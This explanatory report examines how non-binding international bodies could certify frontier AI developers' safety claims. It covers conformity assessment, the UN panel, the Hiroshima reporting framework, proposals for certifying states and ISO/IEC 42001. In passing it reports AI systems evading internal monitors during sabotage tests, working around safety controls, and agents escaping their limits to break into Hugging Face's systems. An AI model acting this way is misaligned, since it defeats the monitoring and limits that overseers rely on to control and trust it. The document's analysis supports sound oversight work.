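# International Certification of Frontier AI Developers' Safety Claims by Bodies Without Binding Powers

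## What does it mean to certify an AI developer's safety claim?

International certification of frontier AI developers' safety claims is a proposed way to check what the companies building the most capable AI systems publish about their own safety. An international organisation outside the company, with no legal power, would examine how the company builds, tests and releases its systems, and would issue a certificate if the company's procedures met criteria fixed beforehand. Manufacturers have held certificates of this sort for decades, but it is much less clear whether one could give outsiders good reason to believe an AI company. That depends heavily on what the certificate covers.

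*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a general-purpose AI system as "frontier" if it performs no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of capability tests. A frontier developer is a company that trains such systems or significantly extends what an existing one can do. A firm that only builds a product on someone else's model does not count. Because the threshold rises with the state of the art, a developer that stops improving its systems can lose its frontier status.

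### What developers claim

Developers make many of their safety claims in system cards and safety frameworks. A system card is a technical report that describes what a model can do, how the company tested it, and what safeguards it has. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all publish them, and Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares cards from the three companies for transparency and verifiability. A safety framework is a standing policy that ties levels of capability or risk to safeguards. OpenAI's framework, for example, has a "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company decided its model GPT-6 Astra had reached this level, which required stronger safeguards during development and before release.

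A safety claim is a developer's statement about a system's risk, or about what the company does to reduce that risk, and it has to be specific enough that somebody could find it false. Many reassuring statements are too vague to qualify. For example, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra makes the hard-to-refute claim that the model is better aligned than its predecessor, which means roughly that it acts more reliably as its developer intends. The same document reports that Astra drew about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, a claim that anyone with access to the simulation could check.

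Some claims concern a model's abilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with stricter and looser safeguards. In it, the company judges that the model cannot substitute for the rare experts a team would need to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon. Part of the evidence came from specialists who tried to plan such weapons with the model's help and scored that help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median score was 2, and no expert has yet given any Anthropic model a 4, which represents the insight of a world-leading specialist. The claim thus combines an evaluation, which is a test of what a model can do or tends to do, with a judgement about the results. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, accepted the same judgement about the successor model but asked what higher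 number would have changed it.

Other claims concern safeguards, which are meant to prevent a model's abilities from being misused. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model past its safeguards, and Anthropic reports that it has found no evidence of a critical-severity one for Fable 5.1. The weight of that claim depends on how hard people looked. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocked requests for Fable 5.2 in early testing and described the safeguards as equally robust. An outsider would want somebody to examine the claim of robustness, which is harder to check than a count of blocked requests.

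Developers also make claims about their own conduct. OpenAI says that it monitors everything Astra and similar models do inside the company, including their chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out to reach an answer), and that it runs an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use. A certificate about process would naturally cover such claims. But the different kinds of claim depend on one another. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses numbered claims to make its case about misalignment, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that catastrophic harm from known misalignment is likely to be mitigated. It supports these claims with a detailed description of how the company monitors internal use. If the monitoring had gaps, the conclusion about risk would be weaker too.

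### Who does the assessing

The standard vocabulary comes from *Conformity assessment* (2020), published by ISO and IEC, the two organisations that write most international technical standards. It sorts assessments by who performs them. In a first-party assessment, the provider examines itself, as Anthropic did when it ran most of its Fable 5.1 evaluations in-house. A second-party assessment is done by someone with a user's interest in what is being assessed, such as a large customer or a government purchasing office. A third-party assessment is done by someone who is independent of the provider and has no user interest.

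Under the ISO/IEC definitions, an outside consultant who assesses a company on its behalf and under its control is doing first-party work, not third-party work. The definitions also distinguish independence, which is freedom from another's control, from impartiality, which is objectivity about the result, so an assessor can have one without the other.

Only a third party can certify. A company's attestation of its own conformity is technically called a "declaration", so a system card, however careful, is at most a declaration. Outside testing does not amount to certification either. The UK AI Security Institute and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, both tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release, but this was evaluation. To certify the model or the company, they would have had to measure it against criteria set in advance and then formally state that it met them.

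### From standard to accreditation

A certificate comes at the end of a sequence of jobs, and different organisations usually do them.

Certification starts with a standard, a document that lists the requirements. At ISO, committees of experts write the standards, and ISO itself never certifies anyone. A certification scheme then sets out what an assessor will examine, against which requirements and by what method. A government authority, a trade association or the certifier itself may own the scheme. Who chooses the aims behind the requirements is a political matter. The University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute published a working group's report and summarised it in *Global group of experts advises on concrete steps* (2024). The group wants governments to choose the aims, because developers may otherwise pick whichever framework suits them best.

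The next step is the audit, in which auditors examine the organisation's records, systems and staff and compare what they find with the requirements. The requirements must be set first so that the auditors know what information to collect. An audit can cover a product or an organisation's way of working. Audits against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, cover the latter. Brundage and colleagues use the word "audit" more broadly, and their frontier AI audit includes verification, which means establishing whether a particular claim is true. They grade audits by assurance level, according to how much access the auditors had and how far they relied on the company's own statements.

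After the audit, someone reviews whether it was adequate, decides whether the organisation has shown that it meets the requirements and, if so, issues a statement confirming this. The statement covers only a defined scope, though a logo on the company's website may suggest broader coverage. Certifiers normally repeat some of their checks while a certificate is valid, which is known as surveillance, and they can suspend or withdraw it. ISO/IEC state explicitly that a certificate carries no legal guarantee of its own.

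A certifier can itself be checked through accreditation, which is formal recognition, usually by a national accreditation body, that an assessor is competent, impartial and consistent in its work. Sources disagree on whether a certifier must be accredited. Kuch and Kirmes, who work for Germany's national accreditation body, write in *AI Certification* that only accredited bodies may certify. ISO's public guidance is that accreditation is the certifier's choice and that a certifier without it may still be reputable. The ISO/IEC definition of certification does not mention accreditation as a condition, so ISO's guidance probably reflects the term's meaning more accurately. Kuch and Kirmes's view is stronger on trust, however, because the public would have to take the competence of an unaccredited certifier of AI developers on faith.

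Accreditation bodies recognise one another's work so that a certificate from one country can count in another. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (2026) has run the worldwide arrangement for this since 1 January 2026, when it took over from two older organisations.

### International, and without binding powers

That organisation also shows what "international" can mean. Its members include accreditation bodies and regional groupings from around the world, yet HKAS (2026), Hong Kong's accreditation service, notes that it is legally registered in New Zealand. A body is international if its membership, its governance and the companies it assesses span several countries, whether or not states founded it by treaty.

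A non-binding body can assess a company's safety claims, publish its findings and withdraw its recognition, but it cannot fine the company, compel it to open its records or forbid it to release a model. The company gives it access voluntarily, normally under a contract. The body's mandate, the document that defines its job, sets out what it may examine, which criteria it uses and what it may conclude.

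In principle, a certifier without binding powers is clearly different from a regulator. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024) separates voluntary certification from mandatory certification before release, which it treats as a form of licensing. The distinction is less clear in practice because a government can attach consequences to another body's certificate. Under the EU's AI Act, certain high-risk systems may carry the CE mark only after a favourable assessment by a designated outside body, as Kuch and Kirmes describe. The assessor's decision has force because of the law, and without it the company could ignore the same assessment. Doing so might still have consequences, since Brundage and colleagues point out that early norms about access and disclosure can become "soft law" and shape what later, formal oversight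 can demand.

A certifier also differs from a treaty inspectorate. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visit nuclear sites under agreements that states have signed, and a state that obstructs them breaches an obligation. If a client refuses access to a certifier, the certifier can only stop certifying and say publicly why. A scientific panel such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change assesses published research for governments. It does not inspect companies or make findings about any particular one.

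### An invented developer

Suppose that Larkfield, an imaginary frontier developer, publishes this claim: "Every agent used inside the company is monitored, and release stops if a named test fails." An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, using tools such as a browser or a command line. Real developers have reason to make such claims. By the time of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing increased uncertainty after disclosures of recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

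Much of Larkfield's claim concerns the steps the company takes, which a certifier can check without forming a view on whether Larkfield's agents are safe. An auditor could ask for the register of agents and the written rule requiring each agent's activity to go to a monitoring system. The auditor could then pull the logs for a few weeks the auditor chooses and see whether anyone had read the alerts. For the second half of the claim, there should be a document that specifies the test, the pass mark and who has the authority to halt a release, along with dated records from past releases. The auditor could check those records to see whether any failed test stopped the release.

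Outcomes are what the systems do or cause, such as whether the monitor notices when an agent misbehaves, or whether a model that passes the test goes on to behave well when customers use it. The claim implies good outcomes without quite asserting them. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes get past the company's internal monitors when testers set it certain sabotage tasks. A developer in that position could truthfully report that it monitors every agent and still miss the behaviour that matters most.

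Three words in Larkfield's sentence need scrutiny. "Every" describes the company's process, but auditors check only samples, and finding two hundred properly monitored agents does not rule out another that an engineer started without registering it. A figure in Anthropic's system card has the same limit. It reports that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, which leaves out whatever the monitoring did not cover. "Release" may mean release to the public, in which case Larkfield could use a new model internally for months before anyone runs the test. OpenAI makes a stronger commitment, since its blocking evaluation comes before internal use. "Named" specifies which test Larkfield runs, but not how hard it is or whether the company may lower the pass mark later.

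A process certificate for Larkfield would therefore be narrower than the company's own statement. It would certify that Larkfield has procedures for monitoring its registered agents and for halting a public release when a particular test fails, and that, on the evidence examined, it follows them.

### Why the company's word is not enough

All of the evidence in this example is on Larkfield's computers, and some of it should stay there. A full description of a monitoring system would help anyone who wanted to evade it, and real developers already withhold details of how a model might assist with chemical or biological weapons, because those details could help an attacker. Even if everything were published, much of it would take an expert to interpret. Brundage and colleagues note that the company has access to the evidence but also a conflict of interest, and that outsiders who may not have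 that conflict usually lack access.

A conflict of interest can bias a developer's safety claims without anyone lying. Developers compete on speed, and safety staff can come under pressure to narrow their questions or sign off early to meet a launch date. Evidence near a threshold also leaves room for interpretation. Anthropic's framework has a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of the company's own AI progress, and in the system card for Mythos 5.2 the company judged that the model's internal use did not do so. thezvi objected that METR had just estimated the speed-up inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times, with a range from 1.62 to 2.28. METR's estimate referred to a different internal model, so it does not prove the judgement wrong, although thezvi considers the two models close in ability. The day after the release, Anthropic acknowledged in a stock-market filing that it had met the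 threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. The company had written the threshold, held most of the data, and interpreted it with a product ready to ship. An independent assessor with the same data might have reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.2, but would not have had a product launch that depended on it.

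## Which international bodies exist or have been proposed, and what could each certify?

As of December 2026, no international body certifies frontier developers' safety claims. Four existing arrangements do related work. They review the science, give governments a place to talk, develop ways to test models, and publish what companies report about themselves. Several proposals would go further, but the most detailed would certify something other than a developer.

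### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN set up its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in one resolution in August 2025. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel has 40 members who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or affiliation, none may be a UN employee, and all must disclose their conflicts of interest. The UN received more than 2,600 applications, and the General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026. The members elected the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs.

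The panel synthesises existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI. It publishes an annual report, which must inform policy without prescribing it, and thematic briefs when it thinks a subject needs one. Its preliminary report came out in July 2026. The Indian Express' *Why the UN's first scientific report on AI wants governments to act* quotes the report's finding that the institutions needed for independent assessments of capability and risk "remain embryonic".

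The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has already examined an incident at one developer. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced a brief on the breach. The panel's immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. It was more concerned that current training methods can leave agents with goals that nobody gave them, and that such agents may break safety rules on purpose and hide it.

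That is closer to a finding about a company than anything the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change produces, but it is still far from certification. The brief compares the incident with wider research, not with a standard. The resolution also gives the panel no right to see a company's records. The United Nations states that the panel "will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy". This does not mention certification, but to certify a claim under those limits, the panel would have to borrow its criteria from elsewhere and do a job outside its terms of reference. It could more easily help a certifier decide which risks the criteria should cover. The panel's findings do not need UN approval, which would make its advice more credible.

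The Global Dialogue is an annual meeting of governments, companies, academics and civil society that lasts up to two days and alternates between Geneva and New York. The first session took place in Geneva in July 2026. According to Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said 111 of the participating countries had never before joined any discussion of AI. The co-chairs of each session write a summary, and the co-chairs of the 2027 session will also consult governments on shared priorities. The United Nations describes the Dialogue as neither a regulatory nor an enforcement body.

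A forum like this cannot audit anyone, but it could endorse a certifier's mandate. That might matter a good deal to countries that have no frontier developer and would otherwise have no say in the criteria. Neither body is certain to continue, since the General Assembly may decide in its 2027 review whether to continue their terms of reference.

### The network of government institutes

Several governments have institutes that test advanced AI models, and some coordinate this work through a network founded in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member.

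The network began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes the new name, which drops "Safety" in favour of the science of measurement, as reflecting the group's changing priorities.

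The network completed its first best-practice guidance in 2026, around the time of a meeting in Seoul. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), published by the UK's AI Security Institute, explains that the guidance is for third-party evaluators. It covers how to define an evaluation's purpose, choose benchmarks, make results comparable and keep adequate logs. It also covers capability elicitation, which means drawing out the best performance a model can give, so that a weak result reflects the model and not a careless evaluation. Individual members have also published on related problems. Canada's institute, for example, argues that evaluators should be as open as possible about their methods while withholding details that would help someone build a weapon or bypass a safeguard.

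Neither announcement gives the network a certifying role or expressly rules one out, but its guidance could be useful to a certifier. Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer from the previous section, claims that it will stop a release if a model fails a named test and that it monitors every agent. An auditor could use the guidance to assess whether Larkfield ran the test properly. The guidance would help much less with the monitoring claim, which depends on the company's records rather than on how a model was measured.

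### The Hiroshima reporting framework

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the arrangement that looks most like a register of certified companies. In 2023 the G7 countries launched the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Since February 2025 the OECD has collected and published companies' accounts of how they follow the code. The first round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

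A second version appeared in May 2026, with separate questions for model developers, application developers and companies that deploy AI. The OECD (2026) names more than 50 organisations that have pledged to report under it. They include OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI, as well as the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school.

An organisation that commits to the code and completes its report is listed on the OECD's website, with its name and logo, under what the OECD calls the HAIP Brand. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* states that the listing neither endorses the organisation's practices nor certifies that it complies with the code, though a visitor could easily mistake it for a seal of approval. The secretariat checks that the organisation is based in an eligible jurisdiction, that it has answered all the questions and that any supporting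 material is accessible, but does not assess or verify the substance of the report.

If Larkfield reported that it monitors every agent, the OECD would confirm only that Larkfield had answered the question. The answer would still be a declaration in the ISO/IEC sense.

The OECD may delist an organisation that stops reporting or ignores a request for more information, both of which the secretariat can easily establish. It may also delist one that gave inaccurate information or acted inconsistently with its report. But the secretariat does not check for either, so somebody else, perhaps a journalist or a former employee, would have to discover the problem.

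This arrangement would probably need fewer additions than any other existing one to become a certification scheme. It already has a code, companies that report against it every year, a public list and grounds for removal. It would still need auditors, access to company records, and requirements precise enough that a company could fail them. Those are the expensive parts, and companies willing to fill in a form might not agree to them.

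### Certifying states instead of companies

The most fully developed proposal for international certification, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), calls for an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions and leave each government to regulate its own companies. The organization would judge whether a country has written international minimum standards into its law and can reliably enforce them. The proposal draws on the bodies that oversee civil aviation, shipping and anti-money-laundering controls. The anti-money-laundering body, the Financial Action Task Force, assesses how well countries achieve 11 defined outcomes and puts those with weak controls on a "black" or "grey" list.

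Under one version of the standards, a certified country would license frontier models, the firms that train them and the large data centres they run on. A developer would have to tell its national regulator about the training procedure, data and hardware before building a system. Data centres could not rent computing power to an unlicensed firm.

The licensing requirement for models would apply above a certain amount of computation. Trager and colleagues give 10²⁴ floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps) as an example and expected regulators to adjust the figure. Such a standard can become outdated quickly. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) puts the training of GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵ operations, 20 times the example, and reports that 10²⁶ had become the usual threshold for extra scrutiny.

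Participating states would enforce certification by refusing to import goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions. They could also stop exporting advanced chips to those jurisdictions. In the stronger version of the proposal, a state must write these restrictions into its own law before it can be certified. This is meant to address a common weakness of international agreements: punishing a country that breaks the rules also burdens the country imposing the penalty, so every government would prefer another to do it. If the restrictions are already in every participant's law, they apply by default, and governments would have to act together to avoid enforcing them. According to the proposal, this version would take more political will to launch, and the departure of one important market could lead others to leave, weakening the whole arrangement.

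Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a few major players could start without waiting for everyone else.

The main reason to certify states is secrecy. International inspectors with enough access to judge the most advanced systems would learn algorithms and training methods, which they might pass on or lose to hackers. Trager and colleagues note that some states are believed to have used the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to obtain technological secrets. If national regulators do the inspecting, the secrets stay in the country. A national regulator can also act quickly when a company breaks the rules, whereas the IAEA refers violations to the UN Security Council, which is slow and highly political. Powerful states broadly agree about stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, but their interests in AI diverge more,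 which makes it harder for them to trust a common inspectorate.

The secrecy argument is serious for any international certifier, including one that a company invites in. A process certifier would need less access than the inspectors Trager and colleagues had in mind. It could examine Larkfield's agent register, a sample of its monitoring logs and its release records without learning how Larkfield trains its models. But logs of agents' work inside an AI company will often contain the company's research, so this narrower access would reduce the secrecy problem but not remove it.

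Certifying states does not entirely remove the risk of revealing technical secrets, because the people who write the standards may need to know about recent advances. If a developer found a way to train models with a tenth of the computation, systems that the old threshold was meant to cover would fall below it, and explaining why the threshold had to change could reveal the discovery. One proposed solution is for a state to recommend a new standard without giving the technical reason, although this would be less persuasive.

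The proposed organisation would have little coercive power of its own. It could be a UN agency, an independent non-profit or a public-private partnership. Its certificates would not need a treaty because national trade laws would give them force, much as EU law gives force to the assessments behind the CE mark.

However, the certificate would confirm only that the developer's regulator has suitable rules and can enforce them, which is closer to accreditation than to certification of the developer. An outsider's confidence that Larkfield really monitors its agents would depend on how carefully the regulator had checked.

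One optional part of the plan comes closer to certifying companies. The organisation could monitor firms directly at a government's request, and that government would impose any penalties. Trager and colleagues cite Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, who compared his agency's inspections to those of an elevator company and thought a notice from the building's owner would be less credible. The service is mainly for countries that cannot afford their own regulator. Trager and colleagues expect the United States and China to set up their own regulators.

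The design assumes that leading AI states adopt licensing or something close to it. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, a trade-press article, cites a November 2026 comparison by Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University, which found binding duties in California and the EU but a voluntary process at the US federal level. A body that certified states would therefore have rather little federal law to assess in the US, the country where certification would matter most.

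Belfield's related proposal relies more on chip controls. An international agency would certify national regimes, and states without a certified regime could not import the most advanced AI chips. Belfield thinks this is feasible because only five to ten companies matter and many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three suppliers. Belfield accepts that the case would be much weaker if AI progress stopped depending on huge amounts of computing power. The agency would grow out of the network of government institutes, which would have to move from evaluating models to monitoring compliance.

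### Criteria for machines in the physical world

RAISE (Responsible AI for Safety and Ethics) is a Swiss foundation still forming in Geneva. Eric Stefanello presented it on 9 July 2026 at the WSIS Forum, an annual UN conference on the information society. The session's outcome document, *Who Certifies the AI That Moves Among Us?* (WSIS Forum, 2026), notes that the UN now has one body that produces knowledge about AI and another that hosts deliberation, but none that certifies individual systems.

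RAISE would fill that gap for AI that acts in the physical world, such as drones over towns, robots in hospitals and surgical devices. It would write the safety criteria and accredit established inspection firms, like Bureau Veritas and SGS, to assess individual systems. The new foundation would not have to inspect thousands of machines itself, and the firms paid to apply the criteria would not be the ones writing them.

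The foundation's founders doubt that anyone can certify a modern AI model in isolation, because the mathematics for building one is more advanced than the mathematics for guaranteeing its behaviour. They would instead certify the limits around it. For a drone, an assessor would check the bounds on what it can do, whatever the model inside it has learned. The document cites SORA, the European aviation regulator's method for assessing the risk drones pose to people, as evidence that the tools already exist.

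Certifying the restraints on an AI system, rather than the model itself, works best where someone can state the limits precisely. A drone has a maximum height and a permitted area. Limits are harder to state for an agent that writes code on a company's servers, because it can cause harm through any account or tool it reaches. The Hugging Face breach began with agents escaping the limits that OpenAI had set. Still, the approach carries over to frontier developers. Larkfield's monitoring system, for example, is a restraint that could be certified this way.

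RAISE proposes that the certifier be independent of the developer, its insurer and its client, and cites the separation of insurer from certifier in shipping in 1834. It is less clear about governments. Its recommendations call for states to "recognise — not mandate" independent certification, on the grounds that RAISE's credibility depends on not belonging to any government, but a later passage calls for states to "recognise and mandate" it. A mandate could turn a voluntary certificate into a condition for selling a product.

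### What leaders asked for in autumn 2026

In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a group of leaders urged UN member states on 21 September 2026 to "explore creating an international institution" for the most capable models, one "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The call also asks companies for transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by qualified people with sufficient access. It asks governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents.

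The wording is cautious. Governments would explore the institution before deciding whether to build it, and it would enable verification, which might mean inspecting companies or only helping others to do so. The text does not mention certification, but an institution that sets standards would supply the first thing a certifier needs. The demand for evaluators with "sufficient access" addresses one of the main gaps in the Hiroshima framework.

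Twenty-two people signed the original call, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The countries include Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Spain and the United Arab Emirates. Published counts vary because the call stayed open for endorsement. By the Bridgetown summit in November, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, put the number at 32 states plus the Commission, according to *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* on the news aggregator HeadTopics.

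Five days after the call, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards, according to Biometric Update. He cited the International Telecommunication Union as a model for technical standards and the IAEA as a model for verification. He suggested starting with comparable testing methods and incident reports because countries do not trust one another. A convention would be a treaty, so unlike a voluntary certifier, it could create binding obligations.

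Guterres made the UN's own appeal on 23 November, at a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados. Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* reports that he asked for a multilateral framework within a year, "backed by independent and credible oversight". dpa-AFX reports that at the closing press conference he asked member states to "begin discussions" on one, a request that is much easier to meet. According to Noroeste, the framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models.

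The summit produced no agreement. Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* describes the hosts' final declaration as a political appeal without firm funding commitments. Gill had told Goldberg before the summit, in an interview in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, that the aim was to make national approaches more compatible without imposing a single model. "Independent oversight" might therefore mean one overseer in each country. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to decide how hard to push. The General Assembly has scheduled an informal meeting on AI for 15 December.

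Two ideas from the summit resemble the trade sanctions in the proposal by Trager and colleagues. In a video message, French President Emmanuel Macron argued that access to markets should depend on agreeing to the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security, which dpa-AFX says 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wanted AI systems to be sold only with a right to switch them off. Both ideas would use buyers' power over developers, which could make a certificate matter even if the certifier had no binding powers.

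In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 30 November 2026), Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The "independent checks" could become a certification scheme, though testing by government institutes would also fit the phrase. The choice of the G20 is probably the most significant part of the plan, because the United States and China are both members.

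Other proposals include one from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, a plan for a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and Rosenbacke and co-authors' design for a body.

### The United States and China

Most frontier developers are in the United States or China, and Biometric Update notes that neither country signed the September call. Berliner Zeitung found no evidence after Bridgetown that either government had committed to the UN framework.

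Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. A certifier without binding powers would not have such control, so the statement does not quite rule one out. The United States also belongs to the network of government institutes. But the administration seems to prefer leaving the matter to companies. In September 2026 President Donald Trump brought together executives who signed an accord that The Brussels Times describes as focused mainly on self-regulation.

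China has been more willing to support a new international organisation, though not one designed to certify developers. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and the government suggested Shanghai as its headquarters. Li presented it as a way to coordinate AI governance and spread AI's benefits more evenly.

A voluntary certifier could start work with the companies' consent alone, without either government's signature, but government orders could still restrict its access. In June 2026 a US directive required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update. An international certifier would almost certainly employ foreign nationals, and a similar order could bar its auditors from an American developer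 even if the developer consented.

The table compares the main bodies and proposals as they stood in early December 2026.

| Body or proposal | Object certified | Authority | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | None; reviews research and can assess incidents | Advisory | Active since early 2026 |
| UN Global Dialogue | None; hosts discussion among governments and others | None over companies or states | First session July 2026; next in 2027 |
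| Network of government AI institutes | None; publishes guidance for evaluators | None over developers | Active; first guidance complete |
| Hiroshima reporting framework | None; publishes companies' own reports | Can remove a company from a public list | Active; second version since May 2026 |
| International AI Organization | States' regulation of AI; firms only as an optional service | Certificates gain force from national trade laws | Proposal from 2023 |
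| Belfield's international agency | States' regulation of frontier AI | Uncertified states lose access to advanced chips | Proposal from 2024 |
| RAISE | AI systems that act in the physical world, through accredited firms | Voluntary, unless states mandate it | Foundation forming |
| Institution in the September 2026 call | Undecided; would set standards and enable verification | Undecided | Leaders ask UN members to explore it |
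| UN framework from the Bridgetown call | Undecided; includes independent evaluation of advanced models | Undecided | Political appeal |
| Manchester Compact | Undecided; includes independent checks | Undecided | British aim for the 2027 G20 |

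## What does a certified process show about safety?

No international body certifies frontier developers, but commercial firms have certified the AI management systems of several under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard that CEPA, a Washington think tank, calls "AI's first global trust mark". An international certifier would probably start from something similar, so it matters what outsiders can conclude from these certificates.

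### How a company earns an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate

A management system is the set of policies, objectives and processes an organisation uses to run part of its work. ISO/IEC 42001, *Information technology* (2023), lists what such a system must contain when the work involves AI. The standard applies to organisations of any size, so a bank with one chatbot and a frontier developer can hold the same certificate.

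The company first chooses which products, teams and activities the management system will cover. It writes an AI policy, sets objectives and draws up criteria for which risks are acceptable. After assessing its risks against those criteria, it selects controls, which are measures for changing a risk. The standard has an annex of reference controls, but the company can leave out any of them if it explains why. It records its choices and reasons in a "statement of applicability". Designated managers then approve the plan and accept the remaining risk. The company must also assess how its AI systems could affect individuals and societies, including through foreseeable misuse.

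IAS (2021), a US accreditation body, explains that certification runs in three-year cycles. The first cycle begins when the certifier decides to grant the certificate, after a two-stage initial audit. In the first stage, auditors normally review the documents and judge whether the company is ready. In the second, they visit its sites, interview staff and check records to see whether people work as the documents describe. Any failure to meet a requirement is a "nonconformity", and it counts as major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results. The company must correct any major nonconformity before it can receive the certificate. Surveillance audits follow in the first and second years. In the third, the company must pass a recertification audit before the certificate expires.

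A separate standard governs the certifiers. ISO/IEC's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), usually cited as ISO/IEC 42006, bars certifiers from advising their clients on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management. It also bars them from running a client's internal audits, even under another name. Each auditor needs at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year of work related to AI. A year of AI work is probably enough for an auditor to check that Larkfield, the invented developer, held the risk reviews it promised. It is less likely to be enough to judge whether those reviews covered the right questions about a model that might evade its monitors, although audit team members can pool their expertise.

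Before the audit, the certifier must ask whether the client intends to withhold anything confidential, such as source code or raw data. If the certifier concludes that it cannot audit adequately without the material, the audit cannot take place until the client arranges access. A body without legal powers could adopt this rule unchanged, because it only has to refuse to do the audit. The rule's weakness is that the certifier decides what counts as adequate, and the client usually pays the certifier.

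### Which frontier developers hold one

CEPA lists Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among the holders, along with Amazon Web Services and IBM. The certificates cover quite different things.

*Google Cloud's commitment to responsible AI is now ISO/IEC certified* (Manfra, 2024) announced Google Cloud's certificate in December 2024. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* now lists Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app as certified. These are all products or groups of products, and the list does not name Google DeepMind, the laboratory that develops the Gemini models.

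Anthropic (2025) announced that Schellman, an accredited US certifier, had certified its AI management system. The company presents this as independent validation that it has a comprehensive framework for identifying, assessing and mitigating risks from its AI systems. It did not specify in the announcement which activities the certificate covers. On its support site, Anthropic lists the certificate in an article about commercial products such as Claude for Work and its API, which lets other firms' software use its models.

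OpenAI gives the broadest description of what its certification covers. Its *Security & privacy* page displays an "ISO 42001 Certified" badge and says the company's AI management system covers its consumer and business products and its models. But *Product compliance status* (2026), a table of which products fall under which audit programme, has no column for ISO/IEC 42001, and the introduction to OpenAI's *Trust Portal* names four other ISO certifications but not this one. The certificate may be newer than those lists. Still, a customer can look up whether the coding assistant Codex falls under OpenAI's information-security certificate, but not whether it falls under the AI one.

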